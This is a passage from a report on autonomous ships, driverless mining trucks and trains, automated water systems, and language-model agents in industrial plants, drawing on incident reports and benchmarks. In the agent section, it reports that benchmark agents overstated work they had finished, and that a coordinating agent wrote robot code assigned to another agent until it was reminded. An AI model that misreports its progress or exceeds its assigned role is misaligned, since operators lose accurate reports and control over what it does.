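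In the five minutes an officer might need to reach the bridge and understand the situation, two ships closing at 30 knots come 2.5 miles nearer. That delay would leave seven of the 12 minutes in the example above.

### How far the sea trials go

Six ships made demonstration voyages between January and March 2022, in the first stage of MEGURI2040. Before the ferry was certified, engineers checked its sensors and route planner among the islands and heavy traffic of the Seto Inland Sea. At a demonstration in December 2025, the ferry detected a ship ahead in calm water and changed its route. Avikus received type approval from DNV for HiNAS Control, so ships can install the system without further verification. Payne (2026) reports in *Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* that the approval followed a three-year validation.

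These tests show that the systems can detect a ship and steer around it, but they give little idea of how often the systems fail. An owner would need the number of encounters, the passing distances, the rule violations and the number of times the crew took over to judge that. Neither NYK nor the Nippon Foundation includes such figures in its account of the Japanese ships. Measuring the failure rate also takes many encounters. If a system handles 300 typical encounters without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a ship that meets ten vessels a day would make about 36 mistakes a year, though most wouldn't end in a collision.

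Comparing products is also difficult. Michael Kei of ABS writes in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that the industry has no common benchmark for autonomous navigation. Kei adds that traditional testing can't cover every situation a ship may meet, and recommends simulation for rare and dangerous cases. But simulated traffic is realistic only if it correctly models how officers on other ships behave, which the Apache's crew misjudged.

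### Two collisions with uncrewed craft

On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat on Lake Erie ran into an uncrewed research craft just under 16 feet long that belonged to the US ocean and weather agency NOAA. The craft became entangled in the boat's propeller. One person had a minor injury. NOAA lost a vessel worth about $186,000, and the boat needed an estimated $100,000 of repairs.

The craft was holding its position, returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises findings that a pilot ashore was monitoring it too passively for the conditions. Because the craft could not assess traffic or avoid a collision by itself, it effectively had no proper lookout. Only about a foot of the hull showed above the water, other boats were unlikely to detect it by radar or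 AIS, and it had no sound signal to warn them.

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the US Coast Guard for national standards on visibility, collision avoidance and monitoring, and the manufacturer for a more visible design. It also asked NOAA to match its monitoring to each craft's actual level of autonomy. This last recommendation addresses the main failure on Lake Erie, where NOAA supervised a craft that could make almost no decisions as though it could operate safely on its own.

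A second collision happened off the east coast of England on 19 September 2025. The 22-metre vessel Iceni Legend was taking workers to a wind turbine when it collided with X18, an uncrewed survey craft less than five metres long. X18 sank, and Iceni Legend returned to port with a damaged, leaking bow. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) records clear skies and a low sun, but leaves the causes to the final report. CHIRP, a programme that collects incident reports from seafarers, published a confidential account of a very similar event in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. In that account, the crewed vessel was heading into the sun's reflection and its crew didn't see the low craft.

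Both collisions show that an uncrewed craft also depends on other people seeing it, a weakness that better software on board would only partly fix. Neither is good evidence about AI collision avoidance, because NOAA's craft had none and MAIB hasn't yet explained what X18's systems or operators did.

### Stopping is not always safe

A fallback state is the safest condition a system can reach when it can no longer operate as intended. A train can often stop on its track, but a ship that stops its engines keeps moving for some time and then drifts with the wind and current. A 3-knot current carries it 1.5 nautical miles in half an hour. In a busy strait, it could drift onto rocks or across a lane of large ships that can't turn quickly.

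Each alternative works only under certain conditions. Anchoring needs shallow enough water and room to swing. Slowing down gives people more time, but a slow ship is harder to steer in strong wind. Sailing on to a clear area requires working sensors and steering, either of which may be what failed. Handing control to someone ashore requires a working data link. The right fallback depends on where the ship is and what has broken, and it can change several times in one voyage.

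Holding position didn't protect the NOAA craft, because other vessels still had to keep clear of it. In a harbour, a craft may not even be able to hold position. CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number* describes an uncrewed craft and its support boat that left a fuelling jetty and were surrounded by yachts, with no room to manoeuvre safely. It would have been sensible to wait at the jetty. To make that decision, the software or its operator has to anticipate situations that the craft couldn't safely get out of.

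The new international code for autonomous ships requires fallback states but leaves the engineering to designers. Liam Talbot, in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, says this may be the most complex part of the code. He asks how a ship would detect that it is nearing the limits of its approved conditions, and what evidence would show that its fallback behaviour stays safe. These questions are harder to answer for a tug among crewed traffic than for a survey vessel on a quiet coast. They help explain why Polaris and its partners are starting with the open ocean, where a ship can usually slow down or drift for a while without hitting anything.

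### Safety, crews and cost

Kuwahara repeats a common estimate that human error causes about 80% of accidents at sea. Recent collisions give it some support. In 2023, the cargo ship Verity sank after colliding with the bulk carrier Polesie, and five people died. MAIB's *Polesie/Verity report published* concludes that the collision regulations were not applied diligently on either ship. In March 2025, the container ship Solong hit an anchored tanker at about 16 knots, and one person died. According to gCaptain, neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. A system that continuously monitors a ship's surroundings could plausibly have helped in both cases.

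But the 80% figure counts the accidents people caused, not those they prevented, so it can't show how many accidents there would be without them. Designers, remote operators and maintenance staff make errors too. Marina Civil's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist* quotes MAIB's observation that "humans do not make good monitors". That is a reason to automate the lookout, but also to worry about assisted steering, which leaves the officer with little to do except monitor.

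The crew-shortage argument is more concrete in Japan than worldwide. Krogness cites a 2021 industry forecast that the world would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026. Kuwahara says Japanese coastal and passenger ships have already begun to suspend services for lack of crew. On a typical coastal cargo ship, six people keep watch in three shifts of two. If the system replaced one person in each shift, three people could keep watch, and the chief engineer could work from a centre ashore.

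It is unclear whether autonomous navigation pays for itself. Each stage of MEGURI2040 cost around ¥10 billion, and the Nippon Foundation provided over 80% of the money, so the programme doesn't show that an ordinary shipowner would recover the investment. An owner who removes three seafarers also has to pay for sensors, data links and staff ashore. The savings are clearest for survey work. Krogness reports that Reach Remote 1 cuts emissions by 90% and crew numbers by 75%, because a small craft can replace a large ship. A cargo ship can't shrink like this because it still has to carry the cargo.

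Maintenance is another obstacle. Kongsberg describes an engineer who can monitor and control the power, ballast and deck machinery of three vessels from a workstation on land, but that engineer can't replace a leaking pump. Yara Birkeland has batteries instead of a conventional engine room and is never far from port, so the company can send someone to make repairs. An ore carrier in the middle of an ocean may be days from help. Without a crew, it would need backup equipment for every repair that the crew now does at sea.

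A fire on a crewless ship can't injure a crew, but nobody is there to find the source or cool the next compartment, so fixed detectors and extinguishers have to detect the fire and put it out. Helping people in danger at sea is one of a master's oldest duties. A crewless ship could relay another vessel's distress call, but it couldn't lift anyone from the water without special equipment. A ferry with 500 passengers would, however well the software steers, need crew to run an evacuation.

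Leaving the bridge empty but keeping the crew aboard avoids most of these problems, because people can still repair the engine and fight a fire. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* presents fewer working hours as a possible benefit. But keeping a crew saves less money than sailing without one, because the owner would still need to pay and house enough people to take the ship through every strait and into port.

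## Driverless trucks and trains, and automated water networks

Mining companies used driverless trucks long before any shipowner tried to run a ship with no one on the bridge. In *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a review funded by the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH, Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023) date the first commercial fleets of autonomous haul trucks to 2008, in Chile and Australia. These trucks carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. Their fallback state is much simpler than a ship's, because a truck can usually stop on the road.

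### How a haul truck drives itself

The truck follows a digital map of the mine. Staff mark the roads, loading areas and dumps on the map and update them as the pit changes shape. Satellite positioning shows where the truck is on the map.

A central system assigns each truck an excavator, a dump and a route between them. It reserves the stretch of road just ahead of the truck, called its permission line, and keeps other autonomous trucks out until the truck has passed. Bulldozers, water carts and pickups in the same area still have drivers. These vehicles broadcast their positions and have screens showing where nearby trucks are about to go. The system draws a virtual safety bubble around each vehicle, and a truck brakes if its permission line meets a bubble.

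Laser scanners and radar on the truck detect objects that aren't on the map, such as a fallen rock. If the truck loses its radio connection, it stops. How much room it needs depends on its speed and the road:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose a truck is travelling at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second. If it takes one second to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 42 metres to stop. If a wet road halves the braking rate, it needs 73 metres.

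Driverless mining trucks mostly follow fixed rules. Engineers decided in advance who has right of way, how large the safety bubble around each vehicle is and when a truck must stop. Matching trucks to excavators is an optimisation problem. Machine learning is most useful for recognising objects, and older trucks do little of that. At one mine in Haight and Burgess-Limerick's review, trucks couldn't tell a tumbleweed from a road divider. They couldn't detect wet roads either, so people had to notice the rain and set lower speed limits in the system.

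### Rio Tinto's driverless railway

The AutoHaul system drives Rio Tinto's iron-ore trains in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. The Nightly's *Rio Tinto autonomous train derails in the Pilbara at Galah Station* (2024) reports that the network covers nearly 2,000 kilometres and went driverless in 2019.

The signalling system tracks which sections of line are occupied and gives each train permission to travel as far as a set point. A computer on the locomotive stores the gradients, speed limits and the train's weight, and controls the power and brakes so that the train stops in time. Controllers in Perth supervise the network.

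A loaded train travelling at 80 km/h and decelerating at 0.15 m/s² needs about 1.6 kilometres to stop. Cameras on the locomotive often can't see that far, so the train depends on the signalling system for correct information about the track ahead. As with the trucks, fixed rules rather than learned behaviour keep the trains apart.

### Fleet sizes and productivity

China had 2,090 autonomous trucks in July 2025, up from 562 a year earlier, according to counts by the data company GlobalData cited in Mining Technology. Australia followed with 1,024, Canada with 344 and Chile with 208. Together, these four countries had about twice as many as the 1,800 previously forecast for the whole world by the end of 2025.

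The counts combine trucks of very different sizes, and many of the Chinese ones are relatively small. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th "ultra-class" autonomous truck in April 2026. Pitts (2026) reports that this truck carries 290 tonnes and works at a gold mine in Nevada, and that Komatsu's autonomous trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes.

Much of the productivity gain comes from longer working hours, since the trucks don't stop for meals or shift changes. Rio Tinto estimated that each of its autonomous trucks worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a conventional one, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per tonne. The company made that comparison itself, and the trucks may have worked in different pits. Skillings, a mining trade publication, warns against treating Komatsu's reported savings on tyres, brakes and maintenance as general benchmarks,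 because results depend on roads, traffic and geology.

Underground loaders show the same effect. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that operators who filled the buckets by remote control picked up less each time than drivers in the cab, but production still rose because the loaders could keep working through blasting and shift changes. One mine with a spiral layout abandoned its project because the automated loaders stopped whenever they came too close to the walls on the tight turns. Drivers used to force the loaders round these turns, sometimes scraping the walls.

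### What the safety figures show

Haul trucks were involved in five fatal accidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. Because that is too few to compare fleets, most comparisons count incidents and near misses instead. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) classified 998 truck incidents at one mine as it changed from manual to driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as BHP's Jimblebar, in Western Australia, and also report comparisons by BHP and Rio Tinto.

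| Source of the figures | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pascoe and colleagues, from mine records | Driverless and manual trucks at Jimblebar, financial years 2014 to 2018 | 866 incidents per million hours against 968 |
| BHP | Jimblebar and BHP's mines without autonomous trucks | 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar |
| Rio Tinto | Sites with autonomous trucks and sites with manual ones | 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours against 2.76 |

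Rio Tinto's figures show a tenfold difference, but most of its autonomous sites are in Australia, and they may differ from its other sites in ways other than their trucks. Both companies also have an interest in showing that their investment paid off.

The Jimblebar study's direct comparison shows an incident rate for driverless trucks only about 11% below that for manual ones, although the study is often cited for a fall of more than 90% in truck incidents, from 590 to 51 per million hours. At least some of the study's rates must be wrong, because the site's yearly rate peaked at 858, which is lower than the average rates for both driverless and manual trucks.

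The breakdown by type is more useful because it doesn't depend on the hours. Of the 566 incidents with manual trucks, 136 were injuries to drivers. Of the 432 with driverless trucks, only three were injuries, all to technicians. The most common driverless incident was a truck leaving its lane, which happened 190 times. These figures are good evidence that taking people out of the cab prevents injuries, such as those from heavy loading and rough roads, but much weaker evidence that the software drives better than a person.

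### Where manned vehicles and driverless trucks meet

Haight and Burgess-Limerick also examined 53 autonomous-truck incidents in Western Australia's public database, from January 2010 to May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered a truck's permission line, and seven of these ended in a collision.

One of the seven happened during a night shift at Jimblebar in August 2014. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the control room directed a truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers about it. A water cart coming the other way had a screen for following the truck's path, but its driver wasn't fully aware of the planned turn. The truck detected the cart in its path but was travelling at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time.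 The cart's driver had minor injuries.

WorkSafe WA, the state's safety regulator, criticised how the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system. Mines in the state later introduced software that predicts where a manned vehicle is heading, so a truck can slow down earlier.

The screens can also distract drivers. In another incident, a driver looking at a screen mounted between the front seats stopped only about four metres from a truck. Over-trust may explain a third case, in which a pickup drove through an intersection less than ten metres from a turning truck. The truck braked and stopped, but on a wet road it might have slid into the pickup.

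Ten of the 53 incidents were slides on wet roads. In March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar in heavy rain after the empty one slid out of its lane. Mining Technology notes that the state's code of practice had no specific guidance on heavy rain, only a general statement about suspending work in bad weather. After an earlier slide, engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, question whether emergency braking was the best response for a truck already sliding.

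A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019 shows what can happen without obstacle detection. A trainee supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers was trying to find a fault on one of them when another reversed into an excavator that had entered its work area. No collision-avoidance system was running, and the mine had relied on a rule that manned machines must stay out of the area. The bulldozer hit the excavator several more times as it kept moving toward its programmed position. It stopped after 14 seconds, when its control system registered a fault. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

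### Accidents after a stop

Several other accidents happened when a vehicle started again after a stop. On 11 February 2019, a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in the Pilbara reversed into a parked one. According to a press account quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, the truck had stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection. When the connection returned, its laser scanner detected the parked truck, and the driverless truck stayed where it was before reversing.

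CIO Australia reports that Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, denied that the autonomous system had failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly some communication error between the truck and the control room. Neither view explains why the truck moved towards an obstacle it had already detected. At Jimblebar, trucks reversed over banks of earth after staff overrode the detection system, but it is unclear whether anyone overrode detection at Christmas Creek. According to Fully Loaded, the state regulator was still discussing the findings with Fortescue after the Jimblebar collision a month later.

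The causes of a near miss on 29 December 2019 are much clearer. *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the state's mining regulator at the time, explains that a trailer providing wireless coverage failed and two trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and couldn't resume on their own, so two operators went to drive them away.

In fact, both trucks were still connected. The system was holding them back with a safety bubble because other vehicles nearby had lost contact. As the operators were about to board, staff deactivated the last of those vehicles, and the bubble disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

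The trucks had lights showing which mode they were in, but the operators hadn't checked them. DMIRS told mines to define the states in which people can safely approach a truck, and to make those states recognisable in the field. It also called for more robust communication networks and better training.

A truck can also be dangerous when a person restarts it. In October 2018, a worker took manual control of a stopped truck and drove it into the path of a passing autonomous truck. The manually driven truck's system hadn't yet begun to broadcast its position, and nothing warned the driver of the delay. At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, a truck hit an excavator after a communications outage. Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines told Australia's Mining Monthly that the equipment had no defects. The inspectorate advised mines to review how they restart after an outage.

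### The 2024 AutoHaul collision

On the evening of 12 May 2024, a Rio Tinto train with 240 loaded wagons broke in two, leaving 222 of them on the line. Early the next morning, another driverless train ran into the back of them. The detailed account comes from one party, the Mining and Energy Union, in *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024).

According to the union, AutoHaul had applied too much power as the train crossed a crest, which broke the coupling. Six workers gathered at the north end of the stranded wagons to attach relief locomotives. Controllers had to send these locomotives an override to let them approach the occupied track. The union believes the controllers sent it to a loaded autonomous train coming from the south instead.

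The override was meant for trains with a driver, who would stop short of the workers. A supervisor was supposed to check each override before the controller issued it. If the union is right, the controllers thought they had given the relief locomotives permission to proceed, but the system had given it to the autonomous train, which went ahead. Nobody was aboard to notice the mistake. Workers heard a mayday call about a possible collision some 13 minutes before the impact, but they thought it might concern the relief locomotives.

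Rio Tinto said nobody was in the vicinity, Mining Magazine reports. The stranded wagons stretched for about two kilometres, so the workers were far from the impact, but they were on or beside the train that was hit. The union says Rio Tinto had introduced the override to prevent a repeat of an earlier collision, and suspended it after this one.

*Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (Trains) reports that Rio Tinto reviewed the signalling, AutoHaul and its procedures, and declared them safe. *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case* (Australia's Mining Monthly) reports that Australia's transport accident investigator didn't pursue the case, while the national rail regulator continued its inquiry. The claim about the wrong train is therefore the union's inference, not an investigator's finding.

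In the water-cart collision, the December near miss and the union's account of the train crash, the vehicles followed their rules, but people didn't know which path or permission the system had given them. Better obstacle detection might have reduced the damage, but it wouldn't have corrected those misunderstandings.

Keeping people out of the area does more to prevent such accidents. Mines usually exclude all people and other vehicles from areas where automated underground loaders work, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries involving these loaders. Open-pit mines are nevertheless moving towards mixed fleets, partly because converting every truck takes years. One mine that needed to convert 82 trucks set up its system to treat manual trucks as autonomous. This may help the software plan, but a driver can still turn where the software hasn't predicted.

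### Pumps, sewers and treatment works

Water companies have used automatic control for decades. In a simple system, a pump starts when the water in a tank falls to a fixed level and stops when the tank is full. Optimisation software also takes account of expected demand and the price of electricity:

minimise price₁ × energy₁ + price₂ × energy₂ + …

subject to next tank level = current level + water pumped − water used, with every level inside its limits

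Suppose a town uses 100 cubic metres of water an hour, and a 100 kW pump supplies 200 cubic metres an hour, so the pump has to run for 12 hours a day. Electricity costs $0.10 per kilowatt-hour for eight hours at night and $0.25 for the rest of the day. If the pump runs for half the night and half the day, the electricity costs $240 a day. Running it all night and for only four hours in the day costs $180, a saving of 25%.

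The cheaper schedule needs 800 cubic metres of spare storage, because the tank fills by 100 cubic metres an hour all night. With 400 available, the pump can run for only six hours at night, and the saving falls to 12.5%. The company must also keep enough water in reserve for fires and burst pipes.

In many older cities, sewage and rainwater share pipes, which overflow into rivers during storms. Often some pipes are full while others still have room. Software can adjust gates to hold water in the emptier pipes until the treatment plant can process it.

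South Bend, in the US state of Indiana, has used such a system for more than a decade. Sensors measure levels across the sewers, and software allocates the spare capacity and moves valves automatically. The city and its supplier, now part of the water-technology company Xylem, report that the volume of overflows fell by about 70%, or roughly a billion gallons a year. The fall was measured in a working sewer system, but the figure is a before-and-after comparison, so differences in rainfall and other work on the sewers may explain part of it. The system also relies on optimisation, so its results are little evidence of how well controllers that learn would work.

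At treatment works, blowers supply air to the bacteria that break down sewage. A common type of controller measures ammonia in the water and adjusts the air supply, which uses less electricity than running the blowers at a constant rate. This too is usually a feedback loop with fixed rules.

Most of the evidence for reinforcement learning in water networks comes from simulation. Researchers have trained controllers for pumps and stormwater gates on computer models, where they can repeat a rare storm thousands of times. In a real city, blocked pipes or faulty level sensors could cause a controller to flood homes or leave a town short of water. Remote control also exposes equipment to cyber attack. Utilities can limit the risk by keeping the software at the supervisory level, as in the gas plant. A full tank also gives staff several hours to correct a bad schedule.

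### Why closed sites came first

A mining company owns the roads, sets the speed limits and decides who can enter. It can put a transmitter in every vehicle and teach every driver how the trucks behave. But an Australian coal mine with both manual and autonomous trucks found the amount of training its greatest challenge. When something goes wrong, the company can also stop the whole fleet and lose only production. One mine stopped its fleet after lightning struck a truck.

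Public roads have none of these advantages. Pedestrians and cyclists don't broadcast their positions, and it is impractical to train every driver to work around autonomous trucks. An autonomous truck on a public road has to recognise other road users and predict what they will do, which mining trucks largely avoid by reserving the road. Stopping in a motorway lane can also cause a crash. A low collision rate in a mine is therefore weak evidence that the same truck would be safe on a public road.

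Ports fall between the two. A terminal can fence off the yard where automated vehicles move containers, but drivers from many haulage companies still have to collect those containers. The safest layout has a fixed handover point that keeps the drivers outside the automated area.

Railways already control access to the track, which makes them easier to automate than roads. But many national networks carry passengers and freight for several companies, with older trains and public level crossings, whereas Rio Tinto owns both its trains and its tracks. Companies sharing a network would all need compatible equipment and the same procedure for moving a broken-down train. According to the union, Rio Tinto had trouble with that procedure even on its own railway.

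## Language-model agents in industrial operations

Mining trucks and ore trains mostly follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. When something happens that the rules don't cover, such as a train breaking in two, people read alarms, logs and procedures, work out what has happened and decide what to do. Developers hope to automate some of that work with language-model agents, which are large language models that plan tasks in words and act by calling software tools.

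A learned controller takes in a fixed set of numbers and produces another. The one that ran chiller plants in the Trane trial read 50 measurements and set 12 values, and it couldn't use a maintenance note or take on a different job. A language-model agent works with text, so it can read a manual, an alarm list or a shift log, and a person can give it a task that nobody programmed. But it is slower than a learned controller and may take seconds or minutes to respond. It is also less consistent and may respond differently to the same alarm at different times.

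The model only produces text. Its developers give it a list of tools with a description of each. One tool might fetch a temperature trend, and another might open a work order. When the model writes a request in the right format, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model gives its answer. What an agent can do to a plant therefore depends on which tools it has and which requests the software accepts.

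### One fault, from alarm to set point

Suppose scale in the cooler has again caused the gas plant's compressor to heat up to 135 °C. The high-temperature alarm may be one of dozens, because one fault often causes others. *From Detection to Action* (2026) notes that many alarms in rapid succession can overwhelm operators. An agent could handle the fault in four steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Access it needs |
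|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Groups the temperature alarm with others that have the same cause | Read the alarms |
| Diagnosis | Compares the trend with the cooler's manual and past repairs, and asks for a check of a second gauge | Read data and documents |
| Work order | Books a crew to clean the cooler on Thursday | Write to the maintenance system |
| Set-point change | Proposes running at 88% speed instead of 92% until then | Write to the control system |

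For the first two steps, the agent needs only to read, so it can mislead an operator with a wrong diagnosis but can't move a valve itself. If a technician has mentioned the standby machine's leaking seal in a shift log, the agent may find that note, whereas a controller trained on sensor readings could not.

The agent's write access matters from the third step on. Even a work order could leave the plant without a compressor if it has a crew dismantle the standby machine on the wrong day. For the set-point change, the plant can deny the agent write access, so that an operator has to type in the new speed. It can also let the agent prepare the change for an operator to accept, or let the agent write the new value itself within limits that separate software enforces.

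### How well agents handle maintenance work

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets 141 tasks for agents that look after four chillers and two air-handling units. The agents, built at IBM, could search 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders from 11 years. One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use, but the readings show that the chiller was off, so the right answer is that the data can't support a forecast.

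The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when it chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one, but only 38% when it had to write the whole plan first. Across about 881 recorded runs, the researchers found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had finished and 160 in which it recovered badly from an error. In the gas plant, overstating finished work could leave operators waiting for a crew that nobody had booked. Letting the agents ask for clarification raised another model's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

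Those models are now well out of date, and the benchmark has grown to 467 scenarios, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026). The paper finds that failures cluster in tasks that involve counting across documents, combining data from several sources and tracing how pieces of equipment relate to each other. An agent has to do all three to diagnose a hot compressor.

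*PHMForge* (2026) tests agents on 99 scenarios involving eight classes of equipment, with tools that estimate remaining life, compare the costs of early and late repair, and check compliance with safety standards. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 80.8%, which drops to 48.6% when the queries are vague. The lower figure is probably the better guide to performance in a control room, because operators' queries are often vague.

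Many of these scores also come from another language model that grades the answers. On a sample of 30 PHMForge scenarios, the grader's agreement score was 0.61, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among human experts.

Results from a competition are another reason to be careful with rankings. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses entries from a contest with 149 registered teams, all using the same language model. Teams practised on 11 public scenarios and then faced 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar types of equipment. In the part that tested how agents carry out a plan, the public scores of 13 teams had essentially no correlation with their hidden scores. The public leader fell from 73% to 45%, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%. Each scenario was worth about nine percentage points, so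 chance may explain much of the change in rankings. The strongest entries in that part mostly added better fallbacks and error handling rather than new designs.

Results also vary widely with the equipment. In further tests, the IBM agents completed only 27% of 15 tasks about a metro train's compressor, but nearly all of a set drawn from a live maintenance deployment. Plant owners would learn more from testing agents on their own equipment records than from these averages.

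### Agents on power-system studies

Agents for power grids have mostly worked on planning studies. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) had agents search a standard 39-node grid for pairs of simultaneous outages that would overload other lines. Each agent could run only a limited number of checks, and a hidden program recalculated the physics of its answer. The agents differed in whether they found the worst pair, wasted checks on repeats, backed their report with evidence and submitted an answer at all. Marking only the final answer would have missed most of these differences.

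*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) covers the seconds after a fault, when a grid can lose stability. Each model worked through the same study in ten separate sessions. The commercial models correctly identified the one unstable fault among the most critical cases, and the completed runs all identified the same piece of stabilising equipment as necessary to any remedy. These findings cover only the sessions in which a model completed the whole procedure, which the benchmark counts separately. An unfinished study is a nuisance for a planner, but it would be a failure in a control room with a line about to overload.

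The four examples in *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) are also office work: grid studies, substation lighting, lists of materials for bids, and pricing at battery-swapping stations. All four can save engineers time without giving the agent access to a switch.

### Agents that built their own control program

In November 2026, Liu, Zhou and colleagues at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen reported assigning agents to a small sorting workstation (*AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*). It had a conveyor, a robot arm, a camera and two sensors that detect passing objects. One agent coordinated the work, a second was responsible for the robot and a third for the camera. An operator supplied the wiring details, storage positions and sorting rules.

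For the first task, the agents had to place cubes in storage positions in a set order, without using the camera. They installed software on a small computer, wrote a program to stop the conveyor and call the robot, and deployed it. The researchers then asked the agents to sort objects by colour or shape. The camera agent added an inspection program on a second computer, and the coordinating agent changed the control program to match each inspection result with the object that later reached the robot. In a further revision, the robot picked up only cubes and let everything else pass.

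The agents built and revised a working control application. The finished program followed fixed logic, rather than having the agents choose each movement as objects arrived. An engineer could read and test the program before running it.

The problems during commissioning are more informative than the success. The coordinating agent wrote robot code itself, although its instructions assigned that work to the robot agent, and delegated it only after a reminder. When messages from the sensor module failed an error check, it treated incorrect communication settings as the likely cause. It inspected the raw messages only after an outside request, and found that its own code was reading five bytes of a six-byte reply.

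Another mistake would be harder to catch in a larger plant. The agents' deployment report didn't account for the time a conveyor takes to stop, during which an object could pass a sensor. According to the report, the program couldn't miss a sensor signal during image recognition because it had already sent the conveyor a stop command. Liu and colleagues present the trials as evidence of feasibility and give no success rate over repeated runs.

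### What more agency does to a control loop

The sorting agents changed their program between tasks. Changing a controller while it is running raises a separate problem, which *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses mathematically. The paper defines agency as the authority to change parts of the control system during operation, and divides it into five levels, each of which includes the powers of those below it.

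| Level | What the AI can change while running | Effect on the control loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it applies a fixed policy | Behaviour stays fixed |
| 2 | Its own parameters and memory | Behaviour changes over time |
| 3 | Which controller or tool it uses | The loop switches between modes |
| 4 | How the parts of the system connect | The structure of the loop changes |
| 5 | Its goals and the design of the controller | The loop may pursue a different target |

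This differs from autonomy. An overheat switch acts without anyone's approval but is at level 1 because it can't change its own rule. The finished sorting program is also close to level 1, although the agents that wrote it had much more freedom.

Each added power can disturb the process. A new controller takes over in conditions that the old one created, and a slow decision rests on old measurements. For a system that adapts, switches and responds late, Eslami and Yu calculate a stability margin:

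margin = γ − L·ρ − β·τ − ln(ν) ÷ T

Here γ is the rate at which a disturbance dies away under a fixed controller. The other terms reduce the margin to account for adaptation at rate ρ, a total delay τ and a switch every T seconds on average. L, β and ν measure how sensitive the system is to each. The process settles if the margin is positive.

In the stable example, γ is 0.609 and the three terms subtracted from it are 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197, which leaves a margin of 0.217. In the unstable example, the AI adapts much faster, responds later and switches every 0.4 seconds. The three terms rise to 2.800, 0.500 and 1.971, and the margin falls to −4.662. The simulated system becomes unstable, even though each controller is stable when used alone.

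The unstable example is extreme, since the adaptation and switching terms would each exceed γ alone. The shared limit matters more when each term is below it. For example, terms of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 are each below 0.609, but they add up to 0.7. A separate set of simulations shows the interaction better. With no delay or adaptation, the system needed at least roughly 1.3 seconds between switches, as the formula predicted, and longer delays raised that minimum.

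The formula's guarantee is conservative, so a negative margin doesn't prove that a system will become unstable. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants are hard to estimate for a language model, and their simulations used simple equations rather than a language model. Still, real agents have long delays. In one study summarised in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, an agent that searched for information in several steps got about 90% of its answers right but took around two minutes. That would be far too long for holding a valve position, but it could be acceptable for choosing a temperature target once an hour.

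### Products in use and announcements of autonomy

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes industrial use of language-model agents as early-stage and often tied to predefined workflows. Systems that diagnose and recommend are the closest to routine use. One of them, Condition Insight, classifies equipment condition for maintenance staff. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel and colleagues) reports that tighter instructions raised its agreement with a rule-based system from 68% to 91%. Agreement is a useful check, but both systems could be wrong about the same machine.

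Announcements can be misleading, partly because suppliers use the word "agent" loosely. The agents that Yokogawa installed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant do control equipment, but they are reinforcement-learning controllers, not language models that read alarms and plan, so their record is not evidence of how language-model agents would perform.

Research papers can also propose far more than they demonstrate. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the Shenzhen group, describes an agent that would predict failures, arrange its own maintenance and develop new skills. The demonstration used three coloured lights in place of the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. The paper calls direct, real-time control by AI risky, and in its design the agent writes fixed programs that control the equipment.

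### The objection from security agencies

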